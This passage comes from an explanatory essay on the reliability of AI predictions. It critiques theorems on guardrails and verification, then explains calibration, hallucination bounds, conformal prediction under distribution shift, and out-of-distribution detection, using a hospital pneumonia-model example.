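This is sensible advice for a chatbot open to the public, but the proof isn't a good reason for it. Vassilev counts monitoring as a kind of guardrail, so if his theorem showed that every finite set of guardrails can be evaded, it would apply to monitored systems too. Updating the guardrails would only produce another finite set. The better reason is that attackers keep changing their methods, and defenders who observe an attack can block it next time.

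### Kolmogorov complexity and certificates

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and asks whether a verifier can certify every acceptable output. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. In the paper, x records one use of an AI system, including the input, the output and the policy the output must follow. P(x) means that the output follows the policy.

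The paper assumes that acceptable cases are plentiful. It requires that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2ᵐ strings of that length follow the policy. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have a complexity below m − d, because there aren't enough short programs to produce more. At each of these lengths, some acceptable cases must therefore have a complexity of at least m − d, which grows without limit as m increases.

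Hasan then proves that for any sound verifier working from a fixed set of axioms, there is a threshold above which it can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof uses the same search as Vassilev's. A short program could search for a proof that x is complex and then output x, so x wouldn't be complex.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all acceptable cases above a given complexity doesn't follow, because a verifier may be unable to prove that a case is that complex but still able to prove that it is acceptable. Suppose each case consists of a patient's record, which can be any string of bits, followed by the dose, a ten-bit number from 0 to 1,023. The policy allows doses up to 400. About 39% of all possible strings meet it, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 2. (Including the fixed text of the policy in each string only makes d larger.) The records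 can be as complex as we like, yet a checker can certify every acceptable case by reading the last ten bits.

The theorem is correct, but it limits what a verifier can prove about complexity, so it restricts verification of a policy only if the policy sets a requirement on complexity. For policies about what arbitrary programs will do, Rice's theorem already shows that no checker can decide every case.

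Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output instead of relying on a verifier that covers everything. That can be a good design, as mathematical proofs in Lean show, but the argument from incompleteness doesn't favour it. If an acceptable output couldn't be proved from the verifier's axioms, the AI system would have no proof to attach. People could add stronger axioms, but would then have to decide whether to trust them.

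## Can a model's stated confidence be taken at face value?

Most models output more than a yes or no. The pneumonia network gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1, and its developers may present this as the probability of pneumonia. A score of 0.8 can't prove that a patient has pneumonia, but it would help a doctor if 80% of patients with that score had it.

### Calibration and how to measure it

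Statisticians call this kind of agreement calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for a model that outputs an answer Ŷ with confidence P̂. If Y is the correct answer, the model is perfectly calibrated when

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The pneumonia score is calibrated if, for each score p, a fraction p of the patients who receive it have pneumonia. This depends on the distribution of patients, so a model can be calibrated at one hospital and not at another.

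Almost every patient may get a slightly different score, so researchers can't check the condition at each exact value. Instead, they sort the scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with the share of its patients who were ill. Here is an invented test on 1,000 patients.

| Scores in the bin | Patients | Average score | Share with pneumonia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
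| 0.2 to 0.6 | 300 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 0.6 to 1 | 100 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

ECE = (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 20) = 5 points

The average looks small, but the gap is 20 points for the patients with the highest scores.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 100 patients score 0.32 and 38 of them are ill, while another 100 score 0.38 and 32 are ill, a bin containing both groups has no gap at all. Smaller bins would separate the groups, but they are noisier. With ten patients in a bin, the observed share who are ill will differ from a perfectly calibrated score of 50% by 12 points on average, just by chance. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, uses ten bins and warns that the choice affects the results. Guo and colleagues used 15, so ECE figures from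 different papers are only roughly comparable.

### A calibrated model can be useless

If 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a program that outputs "10%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

The Brier score exposes this program. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. The constant program scores

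(0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09

Another model might give 82% to a tenth of the patients and 2% to everyone else. If both figures are right, this model is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.032. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, treats ECE as a secondary measure for this reason.

A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order, but a patient with a 90% chance of pneumonia now gets a score of 45%.

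### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct the scores without retraining the network. The pneumonia network first computes a number z, which can be any size, and then converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T before the conversion. When T is 2, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 99% becomes 91%. Developers choose the T that best fits the correct answers on held-out cases. Scaling doesn't change the order of the patients or the most likely answer for each one.

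Guo and colleagues popularised this method after finding that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident. They suggested this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score by making it more confident, even though the extra confidence may not be justified on new examples. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5 because it fitted random noise in the held-out data.

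Overconfidence did not keep growing as image models became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found that several of the newest kinds were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones.

### When pneumonia becomes rarer

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Hospital B may break this assumption just by having fewer pneumonia patients.

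Imagine that the score is perfectly calibrated at hospital A, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, and that only 2% have it at hospital B. Images of sick and healthy chests look the same at both. At hospital A, the odds of pneumonia before the X-ray are 1 to 9. For a patient with a score of 50%, the odds afterwards are 1 to 1, so the score has multiplied the odds by nine. At hospital B the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same score raises them to 9 to 49. The probability is therefore

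9 / (9 + 49) ≈ 15.5%

A doctor at hospital B who took the 50% at face value would overestimate the risk more than threefold. By the same calculation, a score of 90% would mean a 62% risk there. With the prevalences in Zech and colleagues' data, a score that means a 50% risk at Mount Sinai (prevalence 34.2%) would mean about 2% at NIH (1.2%).

Hospital B can make this correction if it knows its own prevalence, but the correction is valid only if sick chests look the same at both hospitals and healthy chests do too. If the scanners also differ, knowing the prevalence isn't enough. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* distinguishes a shift in prevalence alone from one in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer, given the input, doesn't. The second kind needs a different correction, which also requires the old data to cover the new inputs.

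### When the images change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 80 distortions, such as blur at various strengths, to the test photographs in CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet. They fitted the temperature on undistorted images, as a developer who couldn't foresee the distortion would have to. They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the ECE in points for the median distortion and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions reached or exceeded.

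| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped much less on distorted images than on undistorted ones. Ensembles did better, probably because networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on strange ones. But Rudner and Toner point out that every network in an ensemble may give the same wrong answer, making the ensemble's confidence look justified.

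Later results are mixed. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened more slowly in some newer models as distortion increased, and that models that were better calibrated on ordinary images tended to be better calibrated on unusual ones too. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also reports lower errors for recent models, but found that correcting the scores could make them worse under severe distortion. This could happen if a model was underconfident on clean images, because the correction would then raise its confidence on all images, including those it often gets wrong.

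Sometimes temperature scaling makes almost no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. On images with heavy cloud added, one model had an ECE of 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it. The temperature came from clear images, so it didn't account for cloud.

### Confidence in language models

The two main ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model are to read the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens and to ask it to state how confident it is.

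Early results for token probabilities were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a test in which a 52-billion-parameter model was shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "True" was well calibrated on a large collection of test questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) looked at multiple-choice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of the answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right.

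Preference training tends to damage this calibration. Language models first learn to predict text, which they do best by giving each token its true probability. Developers then train them to produce answers people prefer, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the programs that score answers in place of human judges during this training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right.

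*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three related versions of Mistral-7B, counting differently worded answers as the same if they meant the same thing. The original and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than one that also had preference training. Having a model reason step by step before answering could also spoil its calibration. The damage from preference training may be partly reversible, since the 2022 paper found that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of its preference-trained models on three tests.

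Many users see only the confidence a model states, and recent models differ widely in how accurate that confidence is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by searching for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for almost every answer. In the easier version of the test, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

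Overconfidence was much worse on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its expected calibration error was 51.3 points, and its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10.3% for every conjecture, which was possible only in hindsight, would have scored about 0.092. The study covers one model and one field, and research problems may be unusually hard to judge in advance.

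High confidence can be more informative on other tasks. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had average calibration errors of 12 points. But at the highest of five confidence levels, GPT-5.2's error was 0.8 points, while Gemini 3.1's was still 12. A user who relied only on the most confident answers would do better with GPT-5.2.

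Models may already contain the information needed for better confidence estimates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could estimate a model's accuracy from its internal activity, but the pattern they used was almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence. Adjusting the activity so that the two matched improved calibration.

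Developers can also reward good estimates directly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes methods that add a Brier score to the reward for correct answers. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models kept stating the same few confidence values throughout this kind of training. An extra round of training beforehand to spread out the values helped.

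### Must a calibrated language model state falsehoods?

Better calibration does not necessarily make a language model more truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that under certain conditions a calibrated model must hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, at a predictable rate.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. A result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good implies that about 20% of birthday statements in new text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training data.

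A model that imitates this text well will also produce such statements about 20% of the time. Nearly all of them will be false, because the model cannot determine the dates and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person. The model could avoid this by repeating only birthdays from its training data, but it would then produce those more often than they occur in real text, which would make it miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

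Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". Let s be the share of N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and let δ measure miscalibration. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

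If s is 20%, E is 364 and N is a billion, the error rate is at least about 19% minus δ. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. It therefore gives no reason to expect mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Real training data contains errors, which may raise the error rate further.

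Calibration here compares how often a model produces statements with how often they occur in text, whereas it usually compares stated confidence with how often the model is right. The original theorem also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia.

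The theorem also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates. It is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in the training text, but a user who wanted the truth wouldn't mind. A model could also avoid a false claim about someone's birthday by giving a particular date a 1 in 365 chance, which is well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

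Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose telling models the penalty for mistakes in advance. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This would reward models for abstaining when they are unsure, but it can't ensure that they estimate their chances correctly on new kinds of questions.

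### What the percentage refers to

Calibration is a measured frequency, so its reliability, like that of any test result, depends on the sample size and on whether later patients resemble those in the sample. If hospital B finds that 80 of 100 patients with scores of about 80% have pneumonia, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

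The generality problem also applies to calibration, which can hold overall but fail within groups. If 72 of 80 patients on ordinary wards and eight of 20 in intensive care have pneumonia, a stated confidence of 80% is exactly right overall, but the rates are 90% on the wards and 40% in intensive care. The hospital could check the groups separately, but with only 20 patients in intensive care, its estimate for that group would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

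## Can any model's predictions be given a guaranteed error rate?

Hospital B might accept a model that is sometimes wrong if it could choose the error rate in advance. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, allows this by giving each patient a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the correct answer. If the hospital chooses an error rate of 10%, coverage is at least 90%, however bad the model is. The main condition is that new patients are exchangeable with some earlier ones whose diagnoses the hospital knows. This is perhaps the strongest statistical guarantee available before use.

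### Setting the threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 patients and a 10% error target, it works like this:

1. Set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses whom nobody used to train the model. These are the calibration cases. ("Calibration" here means setting a threshold.)
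2. Give each of them a score that is high when the model does badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. With n cases and an error target of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct. Output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

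Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a patient a 95% probability of pneumonia, the set contains only "pneumonia". At 20%, it contains only "no pneumonia". At 60%, it contains both answers, because neither can be ruled out at this error rate.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Add the new patient's score for the correct answer to the other 99, making 100 scores. Because the patients are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. If there are no ties, the set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is among the 90 lowest, so

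coverage = 90 / 100 = 90%

Ties can only raise this figure, and rounding up can also raise it a little. With 98 calibration cases, for example, the threshold is still the 90th score, so coverage is 90/99, or about 90.9%. Without ties, coverage never exceeds the target by more than 1/(n + 1), so the upper limit for 99 cases is 91%. With eight cases or fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the method has to output every possible answer for every patient.

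The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. If the model produced random numbers, each possible answer, correct or not, would be in the set about 90% of the time, so the sets would have 90% coverage but be useless. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as a way of using a model's existing predictive ability without improving it. Unlike a held-out test, which measures an error rate, conformal prediction fixes the rate in advance, and a weaker model needs larger sets to meet it.

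### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee averages over both the new patient and the draw of the calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates once will use the same threshold for every later patient, and an unlucky sample may have made it too low. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the coverage of a particular threshold follows a Beta distribution. For 99 cases, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

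√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. About 6% of calibration samples would leave the hospital with coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

A hospital that wants more confidence in its own threshold can choose a higher one. If it takes the 95th of the 99 scores, the chance that its coverage is below 90% is about 2.5%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this kind of guarantee with the much older tolerance limits of statistician Samuel Wilks.

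As with calibrated scores, an average over patients can hide poor coverage for one group. If coverage is 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, the average is 90%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. Marginal coverage is the average over all patients, and conditional coverage is the coverage for patients with particular characteristics.

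The badly served group could be the patients with pneumonia. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, answering "no pneumonia" every time gives 90% coverage. The hospital can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis. For pneumonia, it takes 99 patients who had the disease and uses their 90th-lowest score as the threshold. It then includes "pneumonia" in a new patient's set whenever the score for pneumonia is no higher than that threshold. At least 90% of patients with pneumonia will then have "pneumonia" in their sets.

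This is close to the claim hospital B wanted when it bought the model, that the model would catch nine in ten pneumonias. The claim would hold even if pneumonia became rarer, as long as it looked the same on the images, because the threshold depends only on patients who have pneumonia. But a weak model would also include "pneumonia" in the prediction sets of many healthy patients.

### Why coverage can't be exact for each patient

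The hospital could set separate thresholds for wards or age groups in the same way, but not for individual patients. Almost every X-ray lacks an exact match in the calibration data, so the data can't rule out that images exactly like it relate to illness differently from all the others.

Barber and colleagues report the resulting theorem, from work by Vovk in 2012 and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. If a method predicts a number from inputs that never exactly repeat, and guarantees coverage for almost every individual input whatever the distribution, then its prediction intervals must have infinite expected length. For a yes-or-no question, the same reasoning means that the prediction set must include each answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time, which is no better than deciding at random which answers to include.

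Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 90% in every group that makes up a tenth or more of the patients. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99%. Even if all the errors then fell on a single tenth of the patients, the error rate there would be 10%. But the hospital would have to use the highest of its 99 scores as the threshold, which could make the sets very large. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for every distribution can do substantially better.

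The requirement is so hard to meet because "every group" includes collections of patients who have nothing in common. Guarantees become practical when people name a limited number of groups in advance. The groups may overlap, since a patient can be both elderly and in intensive care. A 2023 method handles overlapping groups by letting the threshold vary with the patient's features, and *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) builds on it. But the staff still have to think of the groups, and they may not suspect a shortcut like the metal token.

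### Taking hospital A's threshold to hospital B

Suppose hospital A takes 10% of its X-rays on portable machines, and its threshold covers 72% of those patients and 92% of the others, for an overall coverage of 90%. If hospital B takes half its X-rays on portable machines, the same threshold covers only 82% of its patients.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) corrects for this by weighting the calibration cases. Portable X-rays are five times as common at hospital B, so each one from hospital A gets a weight of 5. The other X-rays each get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold becomes the score at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 90% of the total. That total includes the new patient's weight, which is counted as if it belonged to an infinitely high score. Average coverage at hospital B is then at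 least 90% again.

Weighting makes the calibration sample less informative because a few cases get large weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. Here, 1,000 calibration cases would be equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. The loss can be greater for guarantees about one particular calibration sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a largest weight of 21, where some bounds effectively treat the sample as 21 times smaller.

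The correction also requires knowing the weights or estimating them from hospital B's images. *KMM-CP* (2026) explains that hospital A must have had some images of every kind that hospital B produces, because no weight can make up for a missing kind. The chance of pneumonia given the image must also be the same at both hospitals, which fails if pneumonia is simply rarer at hospital B.

When nobody can describe the shift, it may still be possible to limit the damage. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any data, as long as the hospital chooses the weights in advance:

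coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight on calibration case i, and dᵢ is the most that swapping this case with the new one could change the probability of any event. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If each dᵢ is five percentage points, the hospital loses at most about five points of coverage.

Under this bound, giving less weight to cases unlike the new one reduces the possible loss of coverage. Suppose hospital B replaced its scanner partway through collecting its 99 cases, so that dᵢ is 40 points for the 50 older ones and zero for the rest. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 20 points. Ignoring the older cases removes this loss but leaves only 49 cases to set the threshold.

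The bound is much harder to use for moving a threshold between hospitals. Zech and colleagues' network could almost always identify which of two hospitals an X-ray came from, so the distance between the two sets of images was close to its maximum. At that distance the bound guarantees nothing, although the real loss of coverage might be small, because coverage depends only on the scores, and their distributions may be much closer together than those of the images. But to measure the scores of correct answers at hospital B, the staff need patients there with known diagnoses. If they have 99 such patients, they can calibrate on them and don't need hospital A's threshold.

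### Removing doubtful claims from a language model's answers

A set of answers is less practical for a language model, because there are too many possible texts to list. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) solved this by making the answer less specific. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score below a threshold. The most successful scoring method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.

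To set the threshold, people check the claims in a calibration set of answers. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. The method then ranks these thresholds and picks one as for the X-rays. By the same proof, if questions are exchangeable, a new answer has at least the chosen probability of containing no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. For short biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. Removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points on questions from Google users, and removing a tenth did the same on mathematics problems. Averaged over 1,000 random splits of the questions, the share of correct answers closely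 matched the targets. But each split used only 25 questions for calibration, and the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine points.

The method removed much more in later tests on medical questions. Cherian and colleagues applied it to answers from GPT-3.5 with a promised probability of 90%, and it kept only 24% of the claims. They raised this to 39% by training a better scoring method. They also tried lowering the promised probability for each question until they could keep at least 70% of the claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the method removed almost the whole answer at 90% but could keep nearly all of it at 63%. Across the questions, the promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the share of answers that were correct.

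Those figures depend on what counts as correct. GPT-3.5 itself judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the reference answers. The theorem guarantees agreement with these labels, so it can't correct errors in them.

Cherian and colleagues also found that a single threshold served some groups badly in biographies, where the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method evened out the error rate by removing more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

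An answer with all its claims removed contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied models that could consult reference texts and found that high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

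The guarantee failed more seriously when the researchers replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data as well brought the results back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

### When only the settings change

A guarantee can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They changed only the temperature and the precision of the stored weights. Companies often reduce this precision to save memory. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives the eight models' average coverage at low precision and low temperature.

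| Test | Threshold set under the same settings | Under other settings, average | Under other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14, sorting texts into 14 topics | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Lowering a model's temperature can remove the correct answer from its prediction set. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the set includes any answer with at least 15%. Halving the temperature makes the probabilities more extreme and reduces the third to about 11%, so the set no longer contains that answer, even if it is correct.

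Doula and Mühlhäuser could usually restore coverage by calibrating separately under each of the 12 combinations of settings and using the highest threshold. This made the prediction sets larger, and it works only for settings included in the calibration. An engineer who changes the temperature to make a hospital's chatbot less erratic may not know that a guarantee depended on that setting.

### Is exchangeability an inductive bet?

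As with Laplace's rule of succession, the arithmetic is a priori, but whether the cases are exchangeable is an empirical question. If hospital B calibrates on last year's patients and uses the threshold next year, it assumes that the two groups are alike in the relevant respects. As *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes, exchangeable cases all have the same distribution, so the assumption can fail if the calibration patients came in summer and the new ones arrive during the flu season.

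The methods for dealing with shift replace this assumption with others. Weighting assumes that the images relate to illness in the same way at both hospitals, and the bound on lost coverage is useful only if there is reason to think the distances are small. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to any distribution, but without exchangeability someone has to work out how probable each ordering of the cases is. The post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) concludes that there is no "knowledge-free" way around a violated assumption.

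People can make exchangeability true in one situation. Suppose hospital B has an archive of 10,000 X-rays without diagnoses. It shuffles them, has radiologists diagnose the first 99, and runs the model on the remaining 9,901. Because the shuffle made every ordering equally likely, each remaining X-ray has at least a 90% chance of getting a set that contains the diagnosis the radiologists would have given. This is true even if the archive mixes different scanners, seasons and hospitals. The guarantee requires the shuffle to be random, but it doesn't require future X-rays to resemble past ones.

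The hospital can't shuffle next year's patients into this year's archive, so for them it does have to rely on induction. This assumes less than trusting the model would, because the model doesn't have to be accurate. Coverage holds as long as the correct answers don't start to get higher scores than they did in the calibration data, so a new scanner that leaves the scores unchanged doesn't affect coverage. Adaptive conformal inference methods drop the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the threshold as new diagnoses arrive, but the hospital can only do that once it is using the model.

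## Can a system recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on?

Conformal prediction's guarantee covers only patients who are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Hospital B could still use hospital A's guarantee if a filter sent unfamiliar X-rays to a radiologist and the pneumonia model was used only on the rest. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes a reliable system as one that first determines whether it can process an input and only then uses the network's prediction.

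Such a filter can raise the error rate on familiar images only slightly. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of hospital A's patients and the filter rejects 5% of them. The error rate on the remaining patients is at most 5/95, or about 5.3%, which occurs if the model was right about everyone rejected. For this bound to hold at hospital B, the filter must also reject the images on which the model does worse than it did at hospital A. These may include out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produced.

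### How detectors score an input

Most detectors give each input a familiarity score and reject inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, is the highest probability the network gives to any answer. An X-ray with a 97% probability of "no pneumonia" would count as familiar, and one with a 55% probability as unfamiliar.

Softmax is the formula that converts a network's raw outputs into probabilities, and it depends only on the differences between them. Suppose the outputs for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are 8 and 4 on one image, and 2 and −2 on another. The top probability is 98.2% for both. An energy score also reflects the size of the outputs. If f₁ and f₂ are the two outputs, then in its simplest form

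energy score = ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂)

This gives 8.02 for the first image and 2.02 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would reject only the second.

Feature-distance detectors use the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, called features. They average the features of the training images for each answer, then measure how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. The common Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a difference of 4 counts for less in a feature that often varies by 10 than in one that rarely varies by more than 1.

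Density models are generative models that learn the distribution of the images without using the answers. The detector rejects images to which these models assign a low probability density.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. They also report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Guessing at random gives an FPR95 of 95%.

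### Why density models failed

Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system should refuse to predict on inputs where the density of its training data is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They measured the density Glow assigned to each image in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so on these averages the density of a house-number photograph was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

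A filter that rejected low-density images would therefore have rejected images of animals before images of house numbers. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers didn't give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result partly to variance. A bell curve is highest at its centre, so a second set of data with the same centre but less spread gets a higher average density than the data the curve was fitted to. Images of house numbers have a similar centre to CIFAR-10 photographs but less spread.

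*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that the inputs with the highest probability density may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost never occur, because nearly all the probability belongs to the many sequences with about 70 heads. On this view, a detector should reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density.

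Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that this explanation requires house numbers to be possible, though rare, samples from CIFAR-10. Nobody would expect to draw one, however many samples they took, so the correct density is zero and the model's estimate is wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the image shows, which may explain such errors.

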